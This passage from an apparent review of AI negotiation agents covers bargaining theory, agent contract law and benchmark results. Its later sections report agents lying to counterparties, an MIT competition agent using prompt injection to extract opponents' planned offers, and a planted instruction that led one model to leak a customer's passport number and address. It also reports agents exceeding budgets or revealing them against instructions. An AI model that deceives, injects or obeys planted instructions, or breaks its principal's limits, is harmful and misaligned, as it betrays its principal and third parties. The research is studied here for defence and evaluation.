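If both principals choose the strict agent, the two agents deadlock and lose a sale worth 40. Each principal would prefer to be strict if the other is flexible and flexible if the other is strict. If they must choose at the same time, in one equilibrium each picks the strict agent with a probability of 75%. The agents then deadlock 56% of the time, and each principal gains 8.75 on average, compared with 20 if both chose flexible agents.

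The tactic works only if the other side learns of the restriction in time to respond. A hidden limit of 65 stops the buyer's agent from accepting 80 but gives the seller no reason to lower her price. An announced limit isn't credible without some evidence, since any agent can claim to have one. Human oversight also weakens the tactic. If offers outside the mandate go to a person for approval, as in MACH Alliance's prototype, a seller who hears that the agent can't exceed 65 may wait for the person. A principal therefore has to choose, to some extent, between a mandate it can correct and one that the other side will treat as final.

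Fershtman and Judd made a related argument about the instructions company owners give their managers in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). An owner who cares only about profit may earn more by rewarding a manager partly for sales, because competitors produce less when they expect the manager to produce more.

In a simple version, two firms sell the same good. The price starts at 60 above their cost per unit and falls by 1 for each unit that either sells. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 20 units and earns 400. If one owner visibly rewards its manager for sales and the other doesn't, the first firm can sell 30 units and earn 450, while its rival cuts back to 15 and earns 225. But both owners have this reason to reward sales, and if both choose the incentives that serve them best, each firm sells 24 units and earns 288, less than if both managers had maximised profit.

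Whether owners want a more or less aggressive manager depends on the kind of competition. When firms compete by setting prices for similar products, Fershtman and Judd found that owners want managers who are less aggressive than a profit maximiser, because a high price from one firm encourages a high price from the other. So a principal that cares only about money may still want an agent with other goals, and the best instructions depend on how the other side will react to them.

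### When an agent's acceptance binds its principal

In the United States, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows such contracts between "electronic agents." New York has its own statute, but the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the law attributes their actions to the person who would be bound.

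An agent may still agree to something that its principal prohibited. When an employee does this, the employer may have to honour the deal if it gave the other side reason to believe that the employee had authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, however, treats computer programs as their users' tools, not as legal agents. Whether the software counts as an agent or a tool, a secret limit probably offers little protection. If a seller's software accepts 65 despite a private floor of 70, a buyer who did not know about the floor would have a strong case for holding the seller to the deal.

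The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this problem more directly in its 2024 *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under these rules, the sale at 65 would probably stand, but the buyer might not be able to enforce a sale at 0.65 that resulted from a misplaced decimal point. The model law has legal force only where a country enacts it.

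It is hard to establish what one side "knew" when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the trading platform. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to an LLM agent, which might recognise an absurd price during the negotiation without any person learning of it.

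*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, has become the standard example of a company being held responsible for its chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although another page on the airline's website said otherwise. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It held the airline liable because it had carelessly given false information, not because the chatbot had made a contract. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. The case supports the view that companies must answer for what their chatbots tell people, but it is weaker evidence that a chatbot can accept an offer on a company's behalf.

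### Showing who authorised what

These rules help settle a dispute after the deal, but a buyer's agent also needs a way to tell beforehand whether the other agent really represents a supplier. It can check a digital credential, which is a statement that an issuer, such as the supplier or a registry, has signed with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the issuer signed the statement and that no one has altered it since. The other agent also proves that the credential belongs to it by signing a fresh message with its own key.

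The MACH Alliance's prototype used World Wide Web Consortium standards for digital identity and credentials. Before negotiating, the buyer's agent checked that the supplier's identifier led to a real key, that an issuer it trusted had signed the supplier's credentials, and that one of those credentials authorised the supplier's agent to make commitments on the supplier's behalf. One supplier advertised the best prices in the directory but failed these checks, so the buyer's agent never contacted it. Each side kept its own signed record of the messages so that either could later prove what they had agreed.

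Payment systems use similar methods. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, has users sign "mandates" that record either what an agent may buy on their behalf or the exact purchase they have approved. Standards for negotiation are less mature. The standard that MACH Alliance's developers used for offers and acceptances was still a draft in August 2026, marked as unsuitable for production.

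A detailed credential can reveal too much. If the retailer's credential showed that its agent could spend up to $9,400 on 100 tents, every supplier could work out the limit of $94 per tent. A credential that shows only that the agent may buy tents keeps the limit secret, but then suppliers cannot tell when the agent has exceeded it.

A retailer that wanted to use Schelling's tactic could benefit from this disclosure by issuing a credential for only $8,700. One supplier in the prototype would go as low as $86 a tent, so it would gain by accepting $87 if it believed the retailer would pay no more. But the credential proves only that this agent cannot pay more. The retailer could issue another credential the next day, and a supplier that expects this has reason to hold out.

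## How well AI agents bargain with each other in two-party deals

Recent AI agents almost always reach a deal when one is possible, and the better ones waste little of the surplus. They differ much more in the share of the surplus they win for their principals. Most of the evidence comes from simulated sales, where researchers can compare each outcome with the best one available.

### A supply contract with a known best answer

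Liang and Xu's study is the most useful starting point because they also calculated how perfectly rational agents would have negotiated. In their game, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect high demand (about 80 units) or low demand (about 40), and the seller considers the two equally likely. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

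Rational agents would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer goes first, its offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round.

The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. The baseline group contains GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B, and the flagships are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

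| | Baseline | Mid-tier | Flagship | All models | Rational agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | 91.0% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.75 | 2.93 | 3.25 | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus after delay costs | 65.4% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Deals that lost money for one side | 19.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0% |

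### Whether the agents reach a deal

The 98.9% deal rate is weak evidence of bargaining skill. A profitable contract always existed in this game, so two agents that accepted any offer would have reached a deal 100% of the time.

Some of the weaker models often accepted bad deals. One side lost money in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two are the only models in the study that don't reason at length before they answer, but they are also among the oldest, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. The buyer's calculation is harder because it must estimate sales from uncertain demand, while the seller only has to multiply its cost by the quantity.

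A stricter test includes negotiations in which the right outcome is no deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods between five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and a copy of itself. Neither side knew the other's price limit, and in a third of the negotiations the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum.

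When a deal was possible, the models reached one 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. When no deal was possible, they nearly always walked away, except that with o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. This weakness could easily go unnoticed in tests where a model bargains only with a copy of itself.

Newer models are better at recognizing when no deal is possible. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, haggle over a price with a simulated opponent that follows fixed rules. In 600 negotiations where no price was acceptable to both sides, twelve of the models never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once. When a deal was possible, GPT-4o-mini reached one 52% of the time, and every other model did so at least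 95% of the time.

Some failures don't show up in a deal rate. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with its suppliers. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it finished with honest suppliers, but the models never returned to 10.9% of the negotiations they opened.

Agents can fail to reach a deal even when both know that some price would benefit them both. In one such negotiation, described in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the seller rejected a final offer that would have given it a gain of 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, so both got nothing. More information seemed to make the agents more demanding. When copies of the same model had full information, 17 of 30 negotiations went to a final offer, and demands increased in 13 of those. With coarser information, 5 of 30 went to a final offer, and demands increased in 2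 of those.

As bargaining theory predicts, agents that learn to ask for more can lose worthwhile sales. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Before this training, the larger Qwen3 model closed 97.3% of possible deals as a seller against GPT-4.1 and won 39% of the surplus from those deals. Afterwards, it asked for more and closed only 49.3%. Its share of the surplus in completed deals rose, but it would have earned less overall even at 68%, the top of the range that the researchers report for trained sellers.

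A second stage of training rewarded the models for the surplus they won. The deal rate recovered to 99.0%, but their share of the surplus fell back to 40%. Walking away and accepting a loss both earned zero reward, so an agent could score only by closing deals.

### How much value they create

In Liang and Xu's game, the quantity ordered determines the total gain, and the payment only divides it. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which creates a gain of about 2,160. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units, which creates a gain of about 960. An order of 60 units would lose about 17% of the possible gain when demand is high and 38% when it is low.

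Seller agents that went first proposed 60.5 units on average, which suits neither high-demand nor low-demand buyers. Buyers that went first asked for 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. The agents usually corrected a poor opening offer over the following rounds, which partly explains why they took longer than the benchmark but still captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. About 63% of the shortfall came from poor terms in contracts that were profitable for both sides. Failed talks caused 24% and loss-making contracts 12%.

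How much surplus the extra rounds lose depends on the assumed discount factors. The prompts set these between 0.4 and 0.9, so in the harshest case a gain of 100 would be worth 40 one round later. With these discounts, the agents captured 66.2% of the surplus, while rational agents would have captured 96.4%. Qwen3-Max, the slowest model, fell from 98.7% to 50.8%. But a round between two LLMs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu describe this measure as a stress test. The 95.4% figure is more relevant for a firm whose agents can finish in a minute. The 66.2% figure would matter if a manager had to approve every offer.

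When a contract has more terms, negotiators have more ways to miss possible gains. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases from an MBA negotiation course. In one case, a job offer with several terms, 23 pairs of students captured an average of 87.4% of the possible joint gain. Pairs of GPT-5 agents captured 96.0%, but pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents captured 80.0% and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75.4%.

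The researchers then added steps in which each agent kept track of what both sides wanted and planned its next move. This raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90.3%, and no model remained significantly worse than the students. GPT-5 barely changed, presumably because it was already doing most of this.

### Using what they know about the other side

An agent that knows the other side's priorities should be able to concede terms it cares little about in return for ones it values. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to do this. The Salesforce researchers had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, an agent's prompt included a ranked list of what the other side cared about. They scored each deal from 0, the worst acceptable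 contract, to 1, the agent's ideal.

When only the seller had this list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The share of talks that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%. With 100 negotiations in each condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Sellers then moved towards what the buyer wanted without getting much in return. In deals for a sedan, the final price depended far more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much the two sides cared about price.

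Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by requiring each agent to name a concession and a matching demand before every offer. The deals came no closer to the best available ones, and the failure rate among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%.

This result is hard to reconcile with PieArena, where extra planning steps helped the weaker models considerably. The results may differ because PieArena's agents kept a running account of the whole negotiation, while the Salesforce template covered one offer at a time. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models and cases.

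Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in newer models. All 13 models earned less from simulated opponents whose messages gave reliable hints about their attitude than from opponents who revealed little. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. The loss was smaller in a version of the test with real product prices, which gave the models something firmer to rely on.

The strongest models may struggle more with uncertainty than with using information they have. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for its opponent's price limit, urgency and attitude, the gap between its earnings and an ideal player's shrank by only 1%. When they revealed the true values, the gap disappeared, though GPT-4o-mini remained far behind even then. But haggling over a single price is simpler than negotiating a ten-term contract, and no one has run the Salesforce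 experiment on these newer models.

### Patience and the split of the surplus

Of the variables Liang and Xu changed, the patience written into the prompts had the largest effect on who got the surplus. Each agent knew both sides' discount factors. Buyers won 70.9% of the surplus when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but only 40.2% when the two were swapped. Rubinstein's model predicts an effect in this direction, but the agents responded much less than they should have. Rational buyers would have won about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second.

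Patience, the model's tier, the buyer's demand and who went first together explained only 15.4% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. The calculation left out the provider, which also mattered.

A principal's prompt can overstate or understate its patience. Liang and Xu tested whether this helps, with the other side's discount factor fixed at 0.9 (a higher factor means more patience). When the seller's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more for the seller if the prompt said 0.9. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine earned the most for the seller if the prompt gave the true figure, but five earned more for the buyer if it gave a lower one. No simple rule covers every model and role, so a firm would have to test its own model in its own role.

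These gains might shrink in practice. In the experiment, the other agent's prompt also stated the chosen figure as fact. A real opponent would hear only a claim to be patient, which it can't verify and might not believe.

### Tough openings and quick concessions

In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 won the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 47.2% as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller. It also had the highest deal rate in both, so it didn't have to give up deals to get better terms.

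As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, but as a buyer it conceded the most slowly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It won only 24.3% of the surplus and reached a deal in 86.4% of its negotiations, the lowest rate of any model.

This need not conflict with the MIT competition, where agents with warmer prompts did better overall, because an agent can be friendly without conceding quickly. The tournament's rules also suited o3's style, since the seller always named the first price and every agent's prompt recommended an aggressive opening.

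### Whether the stronger model wins

In Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had $100 to spend, and no one could intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees exchanged the goods in only one version, an all-Opus market where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

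Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

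The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated their deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight participants could compare the two directly, because they had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Some may have noticed a difference, but the group is too small to rule out chance.

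Liang and Xu argue that a model's provider can matter more than its capability. Their clearest evidence comes from negotiations between flagship models, which included these results against Gemini 3 Pro:

| Model facing Gemini 3 Pro | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.2% | 21.0% |

Against the same opponent, Qwen3-Max did much better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer and much worse as a seller, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max, as a seller, tended to ask for its cost plus a margin. When each model bargained with its own copy, buyers won an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These differences persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, so they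 don't depend on persuasive language. They may come from how each company trains its models, but the study can't identify the cause.

The two studies are compatible, because Opus and Haiku are both Anthropic models. When Liang and Xu paired two OpenAI models, the stronger one also did better. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35.2% when it bought from GPT-5.2. Project Deal tested only Anthropic models. Liang and Xu tested no Anthropic models and never matched one company's flagship against another company's weaker model, so it is unclear how large a gap in ability would overcome a difference in bargaining style.

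The settings differed too. Liang and Xu's agents had one possible partner and no alternative if talks failed, while agents in Project Deal could look for better offers and let buyers compete. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers had bid, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing prices and partners well rather than from haggling.

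The tournament supports both views. The top two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished first and second as both buyers and sellers, although they come from different companies. The other three ranked in a different order as buyers than as sellers.

Among the most recent models, newer or larger ones do not reliably bargain better. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 won 69% of the surplus and its successor, Opus 4.7, won 66%. Google's Gemma 4, a fairly small model that anyone can download, won 64%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, reached deals most often, 99.9% of the time, but won only 52% of the surplus. The gap between generations is much clearer. The older GPT-4o-mini won 19%, half as much as a simple script that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

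Such differences add up over repeated deals. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models $100 each and had them make a long series of purchases while paying running costs. The best five finished with $380 to $443 on average. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of its four runs, and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its.

### How the agents compare with people

PieArena also tested GPT-5 against MBA students who had just finished a negotiation course. In a property sale where only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 was always the buyer and won 60.3% of the surplus across 68 completed negotiations. In a hiring case with seven terms, GPT-5 had the extra planning steps and the students had just received coaching on this type of negotiation. The students won 53.8% of the surplus, but with only 40 negotiations the difference could be chance. Zhu, Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matches or outperforms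 trained students. The property result supports this for price haggling, at least when the AI is the buyer, but the hiring result is too uncertain to show which side is better.

An earlier study, *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), was much more pessimistic, concluding that the ability of LLMs to negotiate "does not improve with better models". It compared people and LLMs negotiating the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. The median prices of the four models, each bargaining with its own copy, ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. The models' prices also depended little on which side had the stronger position. When given full details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median price of $235,000 whether the prompts favoured the seller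 or the buyer.

Their experiment could not really test that claim. All four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini) were small OpenAI models. A low price between two copies of one model is as much a success for the buyer as a failure for the seller, so it is little evidence of skill. The published buyer prompts also give $225,000 as a target price, which may be why so many deals ended there.

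Later studies with a wider range of models contradict the claim. Stronger models made fewer losing deals in Liang and Xu's game and won more in Zhang and colleagues'. But as the earlier work found, agents still respond to bargaining power less than theory predicts, and the first number mentioned can still influence them too much.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these negotiations are short and simple. PieArena allowed six rounds, and Liang and Xu allowed ten. The Salesforce car purchase had the most terms, with ten. By contrast, a supply contract between two large firms can last for years and has to settle what happens if a factory closes or the price of steel doubles. Some of PieArena's cases include payments that depend on a future event, but the agents only have to agree on the payments, not deal with the event itself. In most of the tests, costs and preferences also stay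 the same throughout the talks, so no agent has to notice that its earlier offer has become a bad one.

In the simulations, each agent is also told exactly what its principal wants. Zhu, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't express their preferences as point values that can be added up. Project Deal's agents relied on interviews of less than ten minutes, and one of them bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A measure based on deal rates or prices would count that purchase as a success.

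The agents in these experiments also traded without human approval, and Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use them that way. A person who checked each deal could have stopped the snowboard purchase. But reviewers can also reject good deals or reopen terms the agents have settled, and these experiments don't measure how often they would.

Finally, almost all of the tests end as soon as both agents accept. Project Deal is the exception, because its participants had to hand over what their agents had sold. They were colleagues in one office, exchanging mostly cheap items in person, so they had little to gain by backing out.

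## Lying, manipulation and other ways agents exploit each other

Suppose the buyer in the earlier example, who values the good at 100, pays 99 to a seller whose cost is 60. The seller's agent may have lied about the seller's cost, sent a message that tricked the buyer's agent into revealing its limit, or kept pushing until the buyer's agent gave in. Or the seller's agent may have done nothing unusual, and the buyer's agent blundered. The price is the same in all four cases, but a defence that works in one can be useless in another.

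### False statements

The most detailed evidence on lying comes from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose agents haggled over cheap household goods. In each of up to six rounds, both agents submitted a price and a written message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Depending on the negotiation, both agents, only one, or neither knew the other's limit. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each bargained with a copy of themselves.

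GPT-5.2 then judged the transcripts, with access to both sides' true limits. It scored honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant an outright lie, 1 a misleading statement that was technically true, 2 silence without lying, and 4 full candour even to the agent's own disadvantage. It scored credulity on a similar scale, from ignoring the other side's claims to trusting them completely. The researchers use words such as "lying" metaphorically, for messages that conflict with an agent's private figures, and do not attribute intentions to the software.

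When only one agent knew both limits, its honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, depending on the model and role. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". The uninformed agents were slightly more trusting than neutral.

These scores are rough. On a sample of the transcripts, GPT-5.2 judged that the seller had lied outright in about 3% of its ratings, compared with 13% for GLM 5.2 and 25% for Claude Fable 5. One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations by hand, agreed most often with Fable and was stricter than all three models. Outright lies may therefore be more common than the main results suggest. Comparisons between agents are more reliable, because GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 ranked the study's 16 experiments in almost the same order.

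Misleading the other side did not help agents. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, the buyer won 58% to 70% of the surplus, and when only the buyer knew them, the seller won 62% to 68%. Theory predicts that the agent that knows both limits will win most of the surplus.

The opening offers help explain this. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit about two thirds of the time, while agents in negotiations with full information rarely did. For example, a rice buyer that knew only that the seller's limit lay between $1.20 and $2.10 would typically open at about $1.38, even if the seller could not go below $1.80. Uninformed agents made larger concessions later but still finished ahead. Informed agents conceded more to them than they did when both sides had full information. Ignorance worked a little like Schelling's strict mandate, since an agent that doesn't know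 its demand is impossible has less reason to soften it. Extreme opening offers were also fairly safe here, because a profitable deal always existed.

Training can make agents both tougher and less honest. In one study, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was trained with a reward equal to its share of the surplus and no reward for failed talks. Nothing in the reward encouraged lying. As an informed buyer, the trained model moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35 from a starting point near 2. As an informed seller, it moved the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the more aggressive method, untrained buyers paid more than their limit on average and so lost money.

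The researchers also trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. Under one of the two methods, when only the buyer knew both limits, the agents' combined gains fell from 90% of the possible surplus to 83%, because more talks failed. Sellers gained about 15 percentage points and buyers lost about 22, so a firm that bought as often as it sold would have been worse off. The drop in honesty appeared for goods costing from $1 to $10,000, but the researchers trained only this one model, with extended reasoning turned off.

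One possible defence is to ban free text and let agents exchange only structured offers. The results of this are mixed:

- With GPT-5.2, removing the messages roughly halved the uninformed buyer's advantage but made little difference to the uninformed seller's.
- Trained buyers from one method lost almost all their price advantage over an informationally weaker seller, while those from the other method kept theirs.
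- Trained sellers from the more aggressive method still demanded extreme prices, and without messages to soften them the deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% when only the buyer knew both limits.

A ban also removes useful conversation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) found that agents in the MIT competition that asked more questions and expressed more gratitude reached more deals. When a contract has many terms, agents can also use questions to learn which concessions the other side values.

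Another defence is to check claims against records, but records can't verify some claims, such as those about motives. In a simulated marketplace described in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), hostile agents cited real trades from a shared ledger and then invented motives for those trades. This tactic and a flood of time-wasting proposals together reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%.

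### Messages that hijack the other agent

An LLM reads both its principal's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and it can confuse the two. Prompt injection exploits this by disguising a message as an instruction the agent should obey. "Inject+Voss", the MIT competition agent, used prompt injection to obtain its opponents' planned offers. If an opponent then proposed something worse than its planned offer, Inject+Voss asked how it could possibly accept that, a tactic popularised by the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

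Vaccaro and colleagues report that one agent in a negotiation competition was among the best at winning value for itself but ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its opponents were. The competition counted both measures, so the low satisfaction hurt the agent's overall ranking. A principal that cared only about the price of a single deal would have had less reason to mind its opponents' dissatisfaction.

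That competition used a small model from 2024, but newer models have the same weakness. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 openly available models from 2025 and 2026 on tasks such as disputing a medical bill, claiming a refund and selling a used item. The other side followed fixed rules, and in some negotiations its messages contained a planted instruction. The models followed the instruction in 5% to 57% of those cases. In one case, Gemma-4-12B responded to a fake compliance check by handing over a customer's passport number and home address.

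More capable models were not always better at resisting the planted instruction. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had the best overall results, followed it 25% of the time, while the much weaker Gemma-4-E2B followed it 5% of the time. Liu did not test the leading closed models and turned off or limited extended reasoning, so these rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

Warnings in the prompt make agents less likely to follow planted instructions, but they can also make deals less likely. Liu tested two warnings on Qwen3.5-9B, which without them followed planted instructions 57% of the time and reached a deal in 59% of all negotiations. A checklist of the agent's duties, which included treating instructions from the other side as untrusted, reduced these rates to 20% and 55%. A stricter prompt came from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), which presents a benchmark that tests whether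 agents can stay loyal without refusing reasonable requests. It told the agent to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger. With this prompt, the agent followed planted instructions 10% of the time, but its deal rate fell to 26%. Some of the lost deals would have been bad ones, but the agent's overall success rate also fell, from 30% to 23%.

Software can also clean a message before the model reads it. *Market Signal Injection* (2026), which studies attacks on AI pricing agents, describes a filter that removes suspicious labels and comments and puts prices into a standard format. Such a filter may miss a new attack or delete information the agent needs. Restricting offers to numerical fields is safer because it leaves no room for written instructions.

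A firm could also keep its true limit out of the model's prompt and have a separate program approve or reject each proposed deal. The agent couldn't reveal a limit it was never given, but it would have to bargain without knowing how far it could go.

### Agents that give in too easily

Some agents accept bad deals without being tricked. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each acted as a buyer against a seller run by Gemini 3 Flash. The buyers nearly always reached a deal but gave the seller almost all of the surplus. In the earlier example, they would have paid close to 100 for a good that cost the seller 60.

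Microsoft also compared each agent's actions with those of a simple program that gathered information, opened with a favourable offer and conceded slowly. GPT-4.1 fell short of this standard in 95% of its purchases. The other three models usually met it but still got poor terms in about 90% of theirs, so making counteroffers was not enough to secure a good deal.

The test may have been unusually hard on buyers, because the seller always went first and opened above the buyer's limit. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 won 47% of the surplus as a buyer even though the seller went first, but every prompt there included advice to open aggressively. When Microsoft told its agents to push for the best possible outcome, GPT-5.4's share of the surplus rose by 12 percentage points (about 5 of the 40 in the example), but GPT-4.1 barely improved.

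It is less clear how well manipulative pressure works. Microsoft reports that agents were vulnerable to appeals to authority, claims about what other people do and warnings about potential losses. In Liu's tests, by contrast, invented rules and false deadlines barely changed how often agents breached their duties, while planted instructions raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points. The two studies used different models, and Microsoft's hostile agents used more varied tactics.

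Plain stubbornness was more effective in Liu's tests. When a company claimed that its offer was final, agents asked for a supervisor only 56% of the time, although they always could and doing so would have improved the offer. Agents were also less successful when companies opened with very low offers and conceded slowly.

A fixed rule for concessions can stop an agent from conceding too much under pressure, while the LLM writes the messages. But a rule that handles only prices leaves out other ways to get a better deal, such as sharing evidence or asking for a supervisor. In Liu's benchmark, simple programs that conceded at a fixed rate and did neither reached agreement only 10% to 18% of the time.

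### Mistakes against the agent's own principal

An agent can also harm its principal on its own. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell 50 real products from electronics, cars and real estate. Every model played both roles against every other model and itself. The seller knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget that ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where the right outcome was no deal.

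Qwen2.5-7B broke its limits most often, exceeding its budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and selling below cost 7.9% of the time as a seller. Most other models broke their limits much less often, and no buyer exceeded a budget that covered the full retail price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone.

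Some buyers' agents with generous budgets disclosed them when the seller asked, then accepted a price above retail, even though their prompt told them not to reveal the budget unless necessary. Larger budgets also led agents to settle sooner. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the budget that produced the least bargaining than with the one that produced the most.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues also estimated the cost of using a weaker agent. Weaker buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it negotiated with a copy of itself, and weaker sellers received about 7% to 14% less. The paper describes the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the percentages refer to the sale price, so profit would have fallen by a larger percentage. These estimates come from only the 39 cases that every pair of models completed, and expensive real estate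 dominates the averages. Principals may not notice such losses. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker agents rated their deals as fair as people with stronger agents did.

These results are for models available in early 2025 or earlier. More recent tests suggest that capable models break price limits less often, and the strongest models in Liang and Xu's study signed no money-losing contracts. In Liu's benchmark, 15 of the 17 models agreed to terms beyond their principal's limit in at most 6% of negotiations. The other two, both very small Qwen models, did so in 13% and 26%. Models had more trouble when the principal tightened the limit partway through, with 13% of later agreements meeting only the old limit.

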